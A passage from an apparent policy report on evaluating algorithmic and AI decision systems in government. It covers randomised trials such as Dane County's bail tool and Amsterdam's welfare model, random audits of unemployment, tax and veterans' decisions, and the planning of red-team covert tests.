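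The derivation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a defendant learned his score and behaved differently because of it. The second is that seeing scores in some cases does not change how a judge decides the others. The method also defines a correct decision only by what the defendant would do if released without bail, not by whether bail would have prevented the misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a full definition might need both.

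### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes this as the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments in judicial decisions. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which is far simpler than most things now called AI. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about the criminal record and charges to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return that costs nothing.

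The county randomised cases at almost no cost. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. The county assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each defendant for two years.

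The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, 943 without the printout and 948 with it. The printout had some influence, since judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases with it and 69.9 per cent without it. But judges gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group, so the tool seems to have changed who had to pay bail more than how many people did.

The influence did not make decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Imai and colleagues published an earlier release of the outcomes that is detailed enough to put into the formula. For new crimes, wrong releases fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent of cases and good releases rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent. With equal weights, errors fell by about 1.7 percentage points. But a simple 95 per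 cent confidence interval runs from 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more, so these data could not show whether the tool helped or harmed.

The trial also provides evidence about what would happen if the tool decided alone. No defendant's case was decided that way, so the method gives a range instead of a single figure. Even so, following the tool's recommendations automatically would have led to substantially more needless bail than leaving the decision to judges. The same was true of Llama 3, an open language model that the researchers gave the same facts about each defendant. Llama 3 is much weaker than the models available in 2026, so its result is weak evidence about them. But a court that has run one randomised trial can test later systems on the same records, as long as it can work out what each system would have recommended.

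The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covered the whole trial, with more than twice as many cases. It found that the tool had shifted decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, for example, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the score was available and 58 per cent when it was not. But 28 per cent of defendants in the aided group committed new crimes, against 27 per cent in the unaided group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The report also found no significant changes in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

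Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The scores were poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, and bail itself deterred few people. By their estimate, only about 5 per cent of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If so, even a perfect tool could have reduced crime only slightly. Where possible, an agency should check before a pilot whether the decision the tool informs affects the outcome being measured. Otherwise it could learn little about the tool from a null result. Needless bail still matters to the person who has to pay it, which is a reason to count wrong decisions as well as crimes.

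The trial was careful and its result was clear, but the county was slow to use it. The Dane County Community Justice Council, which had commissioned the trial, reported the findings in a later newsletter, *A Renewed Vision for the Future*. It said the work was contributing to "ongoing discussions" but announced no decision to keep or drop the tool. A lack of staff had left the council inactive for over a year and prevented its committee on pretrial reform from meeting in 2024. If the county had agreed on a decision rule in 2017, it would at least have had a default.

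### How many cases a pilot needs

Small pilots miss large harms. Suppose an office wants to know whether a system cuts the share of wrong decisions from p₁ to p₂. The number of cases it needs in each arm is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that does not exist to 5 per cent (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives the office an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). To tell a 10 per cent error rate from 8 per cent:

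n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200 cases per arm

The number of cases needed rises steeply as the difference gets smaller. Telling 10 per cent from 5 per cent takes about 430 cases per arm, but telling 10 from 9 takes about 13,500. Someone has to establish the ground truth for each case, so 3,200 per arm means re-examining 6,400 files. To get equally good evidence about a group that makes up a tenth of its claimants, the office needs ten times as many cases, or a sample that deliberately includes more of that group.

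M-25-21, however, exempts small, short pilots from its safeguards. Keeping the pilot small limits how many people an unchecked system can affect, but an exempt pilot will probably be too small to show whether the system works. An agency could reasonably use such a pilot to check for crashes and obvious mistakes, and then run a proper comparison with the safeguards in place.

### Why a short pilot can mislead

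On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, which had not used research-based risk scores before, immediately began scoring more than three-quarters of the people it booked into jail. The tool gave points for six things, including age, past failures to appear and employment. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared defendants booked just before the switch with those booked just after. The county had not advertised the date, and people rarely choose when they are arrested, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects. After the switch, more defendants were released without a financial bond and fewer were detained before trial.

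In the version they published in 2025, Sloan and colleagues estimated a 6.5 per cent increase in release without a financial bond and an 8.5 per cent fall in detention, "though neither effect persisted beyond two months". An eight-week pilot would have looked like a success, and a county that relied on it would have paid for years of scoring with little benefit. Judges may have followed the scores while they were new and then gone back to their old habits, though the booking data cannot show why the effects faded. The fading is also less certain than the initial effects, because Travis County did not randomise and other changes could have affected the figures more as time passed.

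A tool can also look worse at first and better later because its users change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, consider users who come to trust a tool too much, grow tired of its alerts, or gradually learn when to rely on it. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 took account of such changes.

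Randomising case by case, as Dane County did, makes the problem harder to detect because the same judge decides cases with and without the printout. If she learns from the printouts to worry about certain kinds of record, she may do the same in cases without one, which would shrink the difference between the arms even though the tool has changed her behaviour. She also sees the printout in only half her cases, so she may not come to depend on the tool as she would after a full launch. Imai and colleagues tested for spillover from one case to another and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

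Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning staff to use the tool throughout, never use it, or start or stop using it on staggered dates. An agency can then measure the tool's initial effect by comparing new users with people who have never had it, and the effect of habit by comparing long-standing users with new ones. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether staff have lost the skill of doing the job alone. This matters because the agency may one day have to apply its stop rule and go back to the old process.

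This design needs more cases, because one caseworker's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each caseworker handles 100 cases and 2 per cent of the variation in errors comes from differences between caseworkers, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or almost three. Each arm then needs about 9,500 cases instead of 3,200, spread over about 95 caseworkers. A national tax office could do this, but a county court with a handful of judges would have to randomise cases instead and watch for spillovers.

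### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam got the early steps right but gave up its comparison at the end. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been selecting them by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, so a mistaken flag is a burden on the applicant. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found something, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

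Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the problems with this training data. The label "investigation worthy" was partly a matter of opinion, and over half of the cases had it, whereas caseworkers in their ordinary work flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

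The city's shadow test ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had chosen to measure bias by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured the caseworkers' own bias, which agencies rarely do. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

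The city would have reached a different conclusion about the model if it had compared the share of flags that were wrong, which was roughly 40 per cent for Dutch applicants and 33 per cent for the others. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on the other. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. That was a defensible choice, and it helped that officials had made it explicitly.

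The team then tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. For applications that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not looked at parenthood. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

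In 2023 the city ran a live pilot of the model on nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the system's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists April to July. The results contradicted the shadow test. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It sent more people for investigation than the old process had, and was barely better at picking applications that warranted investigation.

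It is not clear why the bias reversed, though some of the reversal may be chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent higher rate for women would be 12.2 per cent. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women identically. The excess of investigations is easier to explain, because a model trained mostly on suspicious cases will overestimate how common they are. The city could have reduced the excess by raising the score at which it flagged an application.

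By then the city could not reliably tell whether its caseworkers would have done better on the same applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so there were no human decisions from the same period to compare. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed the same applications. The discrepancy may arise because, according to the register, an enforcement officer checked each application after the model had flagged it. An officer who starts from the model's flag is not screening independently, and the applications the model did not flag did not get the same check. The city could still compare the pilot with earlier years, but it could not then separate a change in the model's performance from a change in who was applying. If caseworkers had continued to screen a random half of the applications, the city could have compared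 their results with the model's.

The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with enormous bias. Smart Check had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. This was a cheap failure compared with Robodebt, and the city deserves credit for acting on an unwelcome result within months. But it went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured, an outcome that Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called "a bit like no decision". The city has also repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias.

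### Pilots of language models

Dane County and Amsterdam tested models that compute a score from a short list of facts. Agencies are now adopting language models that summarise and search documents, but few controlled trials of these in casework seem to have been published. Britain's Home Office ran two pilots with comparison groups and described them in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One pilot tested a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, and the other tested a tool that finds and summarises information about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries.

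The headline results were time savings. In March 2026, a minister told Parliament that staff with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than the comparison group, and that staff with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Faster work benefits applicants who wait months for an answer, but speed is only a proxy for the purpose of an asylum decision, which is to protect the people who qualify.

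The pilot also had technical specialists review every summary for accuracy, and nearly one in ten had flaws serious enough for removal, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. Summaries might not get this review in ordinary use, and caseworkers would then have to spend time looking for the flawed ones themselves and may miss some. If the specialists keep reviewing summaries, the comparison with the old way should include their time.

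The samples were also small. Another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament shows that staff logged 334 cases with the summarising tool and 95 without it. Even if reviewers had established the right decision in every case, a comparison of this size would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting harm only if the tool had raised the error rate from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that the search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers by January 2026. In its June decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), Britain's information regulator, the ICO, ruled that the Home Office could withhold requested information about the evaluation, so outsiders have to rely largely on the department's own summary.

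Other researchers have tested language models on past records, which is closer to a shadow test. *Street-Level AI* (2025) used two open models to rank homeless households by need and found that the rankings predicted who received intensive help no better than existing scoring forms did. That is weak evidence against the models, because the caseworkers may not have chosen the right households. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), researchers working with a Canadian child welfare agency found that models could trace themes through a family's case but could not reliably identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. An agency could use results like these to decide which tasks to leave out of a live pilot. Since newer models may do better, it should repeat the test on the version it plans to buy.

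### The objection to randomising public decisions

Many people dislike letting a coin toss, or the last digit of a case number, affect how the state treats someone. Public bodies have a duty to treat like cases alike, and a claimant cannot leave the experiment by going to a different welfare office. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected more broadly in March 2022. It wrote that the Smart Check experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end, and that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

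The usual reply is that launching a system for everyone is also an experiment on the public, but without a comparison to show whether it failed. Before a trial, nobody knows which group will be better off. A random draw gives each person the same chance of being in that group, and it is fairer than letting managers choose which claimants go first. In Dane County the intervention was mild, because a judge made every decision and chance determined only whether she saw a printout. Harvard's ethics board had also approved the study.

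This reply is convincing when both arms are lawful and there is real doubt about which is better. But the Participation Council objected to profiling welfare applicants at all, and a trial cannot settle that objection. A trial also cannot excuse an unlawful system. A randomised trial of Robodebt would still have sent out false debts, though to half as many people, and the government's lawyers had raised the legal problem before the first pilot. So legal review has to come before random assignment, and a shadow test should screen out systems that make obvious mistakes. During the live trial, people in both arms need the same right to a human review, and someone outside the project should look at interim results and be able to stop the trial early.

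An agency can often randomise without denying anyone a service it could have provided. Few agencies can train all their staff in the same week, so some offices have to wait for a new system anyway. If the agency draws lots for the order, the offices still waiting become the comparison group, at almost no extra cost.

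## Checking a random sample of live decisions

Once every office uses the system, the agency has no comparison group, but it can still check whether the system's decisions are right through a *random audit*. Reviewers fully re-examine cases drawn by chance, whether or not the system flagged them. The files that staff already reopen are a poor guide because someone had a particular reason to reopen each one.

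### What flagged and disputed cases leave out

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims that look overpaid, and investigators open every flagged claim. They soon learn how often a flag is wrong, but they learn nothing about the overpayments the model missed because nobody opens the unflagged claims. Complaints don't make up for this, since claimants who received too much have no reason to complain and those who received too little may not know it. If the office later retrains the model on its own investigations, the new version will have no examples of the overpayments the old one missed.

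A random audit avoids this bias because every case has a known chance of selection, though the chances don't have to be equal. The office can split its claims into groups, called strata, sample each one separately and scale the results up to the size of the group. For example, if the model flags 500 of 10,000 claims, reviewers might re-examine 200 of the flagged claims and 200 of the other 9,500.

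| | Claims | Checked | Wrong in the sample | Error rate | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 200 wrong flags |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 190 missed overpayments |

If reviewers had checked only flagged claims, they would have found the wrong flags but none of the overpayments the model missed. With both samples, the office can also work out what share of overpayments the model catches. The model correctly flagged 300 and missed 190, so it caught about 61 per cent.

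Reviewers found 84 errors in the 400 sampled files, or 21 per cent, but scaling the results to all 10,000 claims gives 390 errors, or 3.9 per cent. The rates differ because each unflagged file in the sample stands for 47.5 claims, and each flagged file for only 2.5.

The estimate of 190 misses is rough because it comes from four files. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 480. The office could estimate the total number of errors more precisely, with no extra work, by checking about 60 flagged claims and 340 unflagged ones, since most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged claims, which are the larger group.

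### How many cases to check

If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly drawn decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

The same formula gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after n cases without an error. At 95 per cent confidence, this is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n for large samples. An agency that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore rule out error rates much above 1 per cent, but if it makes a million decisions a year, it could still be getting 10,000 of them wrong.

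A sample with no errors proves even less about a small group within it. If only 15 of the 300 cases involve claimants with disabilities and all 15 were decided correctly, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 18 per cent.

### Deciding the cases again

The sample has to come from the full log of decisions, including those no human looked at. Someone removes from each sampled case the system's answer, its score and any note that a colleague wrote after seeing them. A reviewer then decides the case from the original evidence, and contacts the claimant or an employer if the file is incomplete. The office then compares the two answers, first overall and then for each group of claimants it is worried about. It repeats the check on a fixed schedule and after every change to the model.

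Reviewers make mistakes too, and when a system is usually right, their mistakes can outnumber its own. Suppose the system gets 2 per cent of yes-or-no decisions wrong and reviewers, independently, get 3 per cent wrong. A reviewer will disagree with the system in 0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.9 per cent of cases, and in about three-fifths of those the reviewer is wrong. The office can detect reviewer error by giving some files to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer. Two such reviewers would disagree with each other in about 5.8 per cent of cases, which shows that the 4.9 per cent can't be taken as the system's error rate. A panel that doesn't know which answer came from the computer can then settle the cases where reviewer and system differ.

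Hiding the system's answer from reviewers takes effort, and managers may doubt that it is worthwhile. They can test this by showing the answer to reviewers in a random half of the sample. If reviewers disagree with the system in 6 per cent of cases when its answer is hidden and 2 per cent when it is shown, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the reviewers are deferring to the system.

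### Unemployment insurance payments

American states have checked unemployment benefits in much this way since the 1980s. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets out the method. Each week, every state draws a random sample of the payments it has just made, totalling at least 360 a year in the ten states with the fewest claims and 480 in the others. Trained investigators then reconstruct each claim with information from the claimant, employers and third parties. They check whether the claimant had earned enough to qualify, how the last job ended, and whether the claimant was available for work and seeking it that week. In the 2024 round, they completed 97.8 per cent of the paid cases. The method works the same way whether a clerk or a computer approved the payment.

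The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* estimates from investigators' findings that states overpaid 12.65 per cent of benefits, or $4.6 billion, in the year to June 2025, and underpaid 0.5 per cent, or $179 million. The national figure is fairly precise, but the estimate for a single state with 480 sampled cases and a similar error rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

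The underpayment figure covers only people who received something. To find people whom states wrongly refused, investigators have since 2001 also sampled denials, 150 a year in each state for each of three types of reason. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from a workers' rights group, uses this programme to check states' rates of improper denial. The evidence is thinner than for payments because investigators look only at the reason the state gave for refusing, and in 2024 they did not interview the claimant in 41 to 56 per cent of denials, depending on the type, compared with 19 per cent of payments.

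A more basic weakness is that investigators judge each case by the state's official written policies as well as its law. If a policy conflicts with the law, as Robodebt's income averaging did, they could mark unlawful refusals as correct.

Measuring the errors has not eliminated them. The overpayment rate was 9.7 per cent in the 2004 figures, peaked at 21 per cent in the 2022 figures and was still well above the 2004 rate in 2025. This happened even though the U.S. Department of Labor has used a narrower definition of overpayment since 2014. The department's goal for the 2026 fiscal year is 9.9 per cent, close to the 2004 rate.

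### Random tax audits and racial disparity

Random audits can also reveal that a system is pursuing the wrong aim. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses ordinary audits to pursue returns that look suspicious. It also runs about 13,500 to 15,500 research audits a year on a stratified random sample, examining nearly every line of each return. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of audit in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* to study whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others and, if so, why.

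The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used these probabilities, with about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 ordinary audits, to calculate the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others in two ways. One method weights each return by the probability, and the other fits a line relating audits to the probability. Voter records in which people had stated their race suggested that the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it. The true figure should therefore lie between the two estimates, which put the audit rate for Black taxpayers at 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate for others.

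Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS mostly selects these returns by computer, without using race. A higher audit rate could still be justified if Black claimants underreported more tax. Ordinary audits can't settle this, because they show underreporting only on the returns the IRS chose. The researchers needed the audit rate for people in each group who underreported the same amount, k, and got it from Bayes' rule:

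Pr(audited | group, k) = Pr(k | audited, group) × Pr(audited | group) ÷ Pr(k | group)

The last term is the share of the whole group that underreported by that amount, which only the random audits can measure. For example, suppose the IRS audits 3 per cent of a group, 20 per cent of those audited underreported by about $5,000, and random audits show that 10 per cent of the whole group did. The audit rate for group members who underreported by that amount is then 0.20 × 0.03 ÷ 0.10, or 6 per cent. Elzayn and colleagues made this calculation for real EITC claimants and found that Black claimants had the higher audit rate at every level of underreporting.

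The researchers then pooled nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and treated the EITC returns among them as a small population whose audit results they knew. They could test any selection rule by using it to choose 1.45 per cent of these returns, the same share that the IRS audited, and seeing whom it picked.

| Rule for choosing EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audited return |
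|---|---|---|---|
| What the IRS did | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not simulated |
| Highest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Highest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Highest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Highest actual underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The rule based on predicted overclaimed credits produced nearly the same disparity as the IRS's own selection. Public documents also describe the main EITC selection program as aimed at people who don't qualify for credits. A rule based on all unpaid tax would have found more money and reversed the disparity. The people who owed the most had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and few of them were Black. Errors in claiming children, which a focus on credits detects, were more common among Black claimants,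 perhaps partly because the eligibility rules are a poor fit for some families.

Poor prediction probably widened the gap beyond what the choice of aim explains. Even a perfect search for overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, but the actual gap was 1.96. One possible reason for the poor prediction is that birth records more often lacked the father's identity for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

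Congress does not require the IRS to put credits ahead of other unpaid tax, so the system seems to have drifted towards a proxy that was convenient because these audits are cheap. An EITC audit cost $23.09 on average, but $369.70 if the return had substantial business income. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that pursuing all unpaid tax with the same number of audits would raise costs nearly tenfold, but that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. A manager who counted audits per dollar would not have noticed a problem with the old rule.

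The results of the ordinary audits were also unreliable as ground truth. The IRS does most of these audits by post and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Taxpayers who don't reply may still be eligible, and Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. An agency that scores its model on these results will count an unanswered letter as a correct prediction. The GAO asked the IRS to look separately at audits that ended because the taxpayer didn't reply. In January 2025 the IRS said that its review of the program that June would include three versions of its "no-change" rate, the share of audits that alter nothing.

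### What the IRS changed

The study first appeared in January 2023. By September, the IRS commissioner had acknowledged in a letter to the Senate Finance Committee (IRS 2023) that internal work had validated the study's general findings. He promised substantially fewer postal audits of the EITC and similar credits. He also reported that the IRS had adjusted how its risk scores used information about where children live, and would pilot two alternative ways of selecting returns.

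TIGTA's follow-up report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), found that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53 per cent from 183,607 the year before. The IRS had also put a new scoring model into use. One of the two pilots was testing audits of business expenses on returns that claimed credits, an approach that follows directly from the study's simulations. The other, a machine-learning model meant to compete with the existing selection program, had not started when the inspectors described it.

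The IRS planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers once most of the new audits had closed, but it had set no goal for reducing the disparity. The fall in the number of audits doesn't show that the disparity shrank. Halving EITC audits means fewer needless audit letters to Black taxpayers, but if the IRS chose returns the same way as before, Black claimants would still be about three times as likely as other claimants to get one. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. It still responded quickly compared with the response to Robodebt, because it had data that could prove it wrong and had let outside researchers analyze them.

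### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

An agency can also draw a good random sample and learn very little. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' challenges to decisions on disability and other benefits. Its judges are human, but its quality checks are much like those an agency might set up for an AI system. Starting in 1998, a team of staff attorneys read a random sample of draft decisions before the Board issued them. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it.

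The attorneys reviewed 5 to 10 per cent of drafts, with the express aim of reducing reversals. Because the drafts were chosen at random, the programme was also an experiment. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare later appeals in reviewed and unreviewed cases. It found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the decisions failed on appeal.

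Meanwhile, the Board was telling Congress that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account of the study from Ho's institute at Stanford, reports that the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the review team had passed as free of error. Veterans presumably appeal the weakest decisions, so this figure probably overstates the error rate among all the decisions the team passed. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases doesn't have this problem.

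The team was very deferential in counting errors, which probably explains both results. If attorneys object to only 5 to 9 per cent of drafts, they can't improve the rest. The Board also had little reason to want a stricter standard, since more objections would have lowered its published score. David Ames, one of the study's authors, had run the review office and came to suspect its work was not helping veterans. Ho and Marcus wrote in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board "no incentive to improve".

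Deference was partly an overcorrection to a 2002 GAO finding that the Board's measure was too strict, because it counted formatting faults that would not lead a court to reverse a decision. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) recorded that the Board then stopped counting any error that could not lead a court to reverse a decision or send it back. The Board also began sampling decisions from the end of the fiscal year, which it had been leaving out, but it had still not fixed the weighting in its accuracy formula.

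The problems remained in 2023, when Elizabeth Curda, a GAO director, described them to Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023). She testified that the Board was sampling about 300 drafts a month, enough to estimate its monthly accuracy rate to within five percentage points. But its attorneys looked only for "undebatable" errors, and they told the judge about an error only if most of the team and its chief agreed. The judge could ignore the error, and the Board did not track whether errors were corrected. It had also lost data, so auditors could not verify its accuracy rate for two of four years. Over the previous three years, the court had sent back about 80 per cent of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings.

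The margin of error was therefore irrelevant, because it describes only how far chance might have moved the count of undebatable errors. A larger sample would only have measured that count more exactly. The attorneys also started from the judge's draft and looked for a flaw in it, rather than deciding the case themselves. An agency that shows reviewers an AI system's decision and asks whether it is clearly wrong should expect similarly flattering results.

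### Cases with no agreed right answer

The Board's standard has a serious argument behind it. Judges are supposed to exercise independent judgment, and two careful people can read the same medical evidence and disagree about whether military service caused a back injury. It seems unfair to call a judge's decision an error just because a reviewer would have decided differently.

An agency can use the rate at which caseworkers disagree with each other as a benchmark for the system. Suppose two caseworkers who decide the same files separately disagree on 20 per cent of them. If the system disagrees with a caseworker on 21 per cent, it does so about as often as a colleague would. If it disagrees on 35 per cent, the agency should find out why. The agency should also check the direction of the disagreements. If nearly all of them are cases where the system refused someone the caseworker approved,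 ordinary differences of opinion don't fully explain them.

This benchmark can miss a bias that caseworkers share, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did, because a system that copies the bias will agree with them. High disagreement among caseworkers is also a finding in itself, since it means that a claimant's result depends heavily on who opens the file. The Board rejected Curda's recommendation that it study how consistently its judges decide, though it broadly accepted her other three.

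For some decisions, even careful review can't answer every question. A random audit of bail decisions can check whether the system had the right criminal record and whether the judge followed the law, but only a randomised trial like Dane County's can show whether the system adds to needless bail orders.

### What random audits cost

Most randomly chosen cases turn out to be fine, so auditing them recovers less money per hour than auditing suspicious ones. That makes random audits an obvious target for budget cuts, but only about 2 per cent of IRS audits for 2014 were random research audits, and their files also let researchers test selection rules that the IRS had never tried.

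Random checks also burden the people selected, who have done nothing to attract attention and can spend weeks finding documents. In ordinary audits of low-income taxpayers, the IRS usually freezes the refund until it has finished. An agency can reduce the burden by starting with records it already holds, contacting people only to fill gaps and paying them in the meantime. It should also make sure that people don't automatically lose a benefit for failing to answer a letter, because that could hurt them and a missed reply doesn't show whether they were eligible.

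The precision of a sample depends almost entirely on how many cases reviewers check, not on their share of the total, so checking 300 files gives about the same precision for a million decisions as for 10,000. A small court or council would therefore have to spend a much larger part of its budget than a large agency to get the same precision. If several small bodies use the same software under the same rules, they could pool their samples. Pooling would show whether the software has a common fault but might hide a problem in one office.

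## Testing with red teams and staged cases

Random audits show how a system handles ordinary cases, but they usually miss failures that are very rare or that happen only when someone provokes them. If a benefits chatbot reveals another claimant's records in one conversation out of 10,000, an audit of 300 conversations has only a 3 per cent chance of including one. Airport screening is an extreme example because almost no passengers carry bombs. Inspectors could re-examine a million real bags without learning whether the scanners can detect a bomb.

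A *red team* is a group that an agency assigns to make a system fail, so that the agency can fix the system's weaknesses before they do harm. Many red teams use *covert tests*, in which they present a staged case to the staff and the system as if it were real. The testers know the right answer because they invented the case, while reviewers in a random audit have to reconstruct it from payslips and letters. Armed forces use exercises for a similar purpose.

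### Planning a covert test

The red team needs a sponsor who ranks above the system's managers, since the results may embarrass them. The sponsor authorises the work in writing, keeps a confidential list of the staged cases and can stop the test. Without that list, a staged claim could lead to a real fraud investigation or payment.

The sponsor and the team then choose which failures to look for, starting with the most harmful. Testers who rely on habit can overlook those failures. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees screening at about 440 US airports, runs its own covert tests, which GAO reviewed in *Aviation Security* (2019). TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for pre-vetted passengers. Yet only one of the 30 scenarios for fiscal year 2017 at the office that tested screeners' performance used such a lane. The office's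 officials told GAO that they relied mainly on professional judgment.

Staged cases also have to look real. A second TSA office, Inspection, gave its testers detailed stories about why they were travelling. It warned the airport's security director only just before a test began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word spreads quickly among screeners. It also chose airports at random so it could draw conclusions about airports it had not visited.

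Before the test, the team writes down the correct response to each case and the acceptable reasons for excluding a result. Afterwards it records the step at which each failure happened, because a manager can't tell what to fix from a failure rate alone. This can be difficult. TSA's performance testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take the procedure seriously. Some told GAO they chose one by default after ruling out the other two.

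After a repair, the team tests again with new cases of the same kind, because staff or a vendor may have fixed only the examples they saw. TSA often didn't get that far. Its Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses to an agency-wide repair process that began in 2015, and by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them. TSA sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

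### When the people being tested can tell

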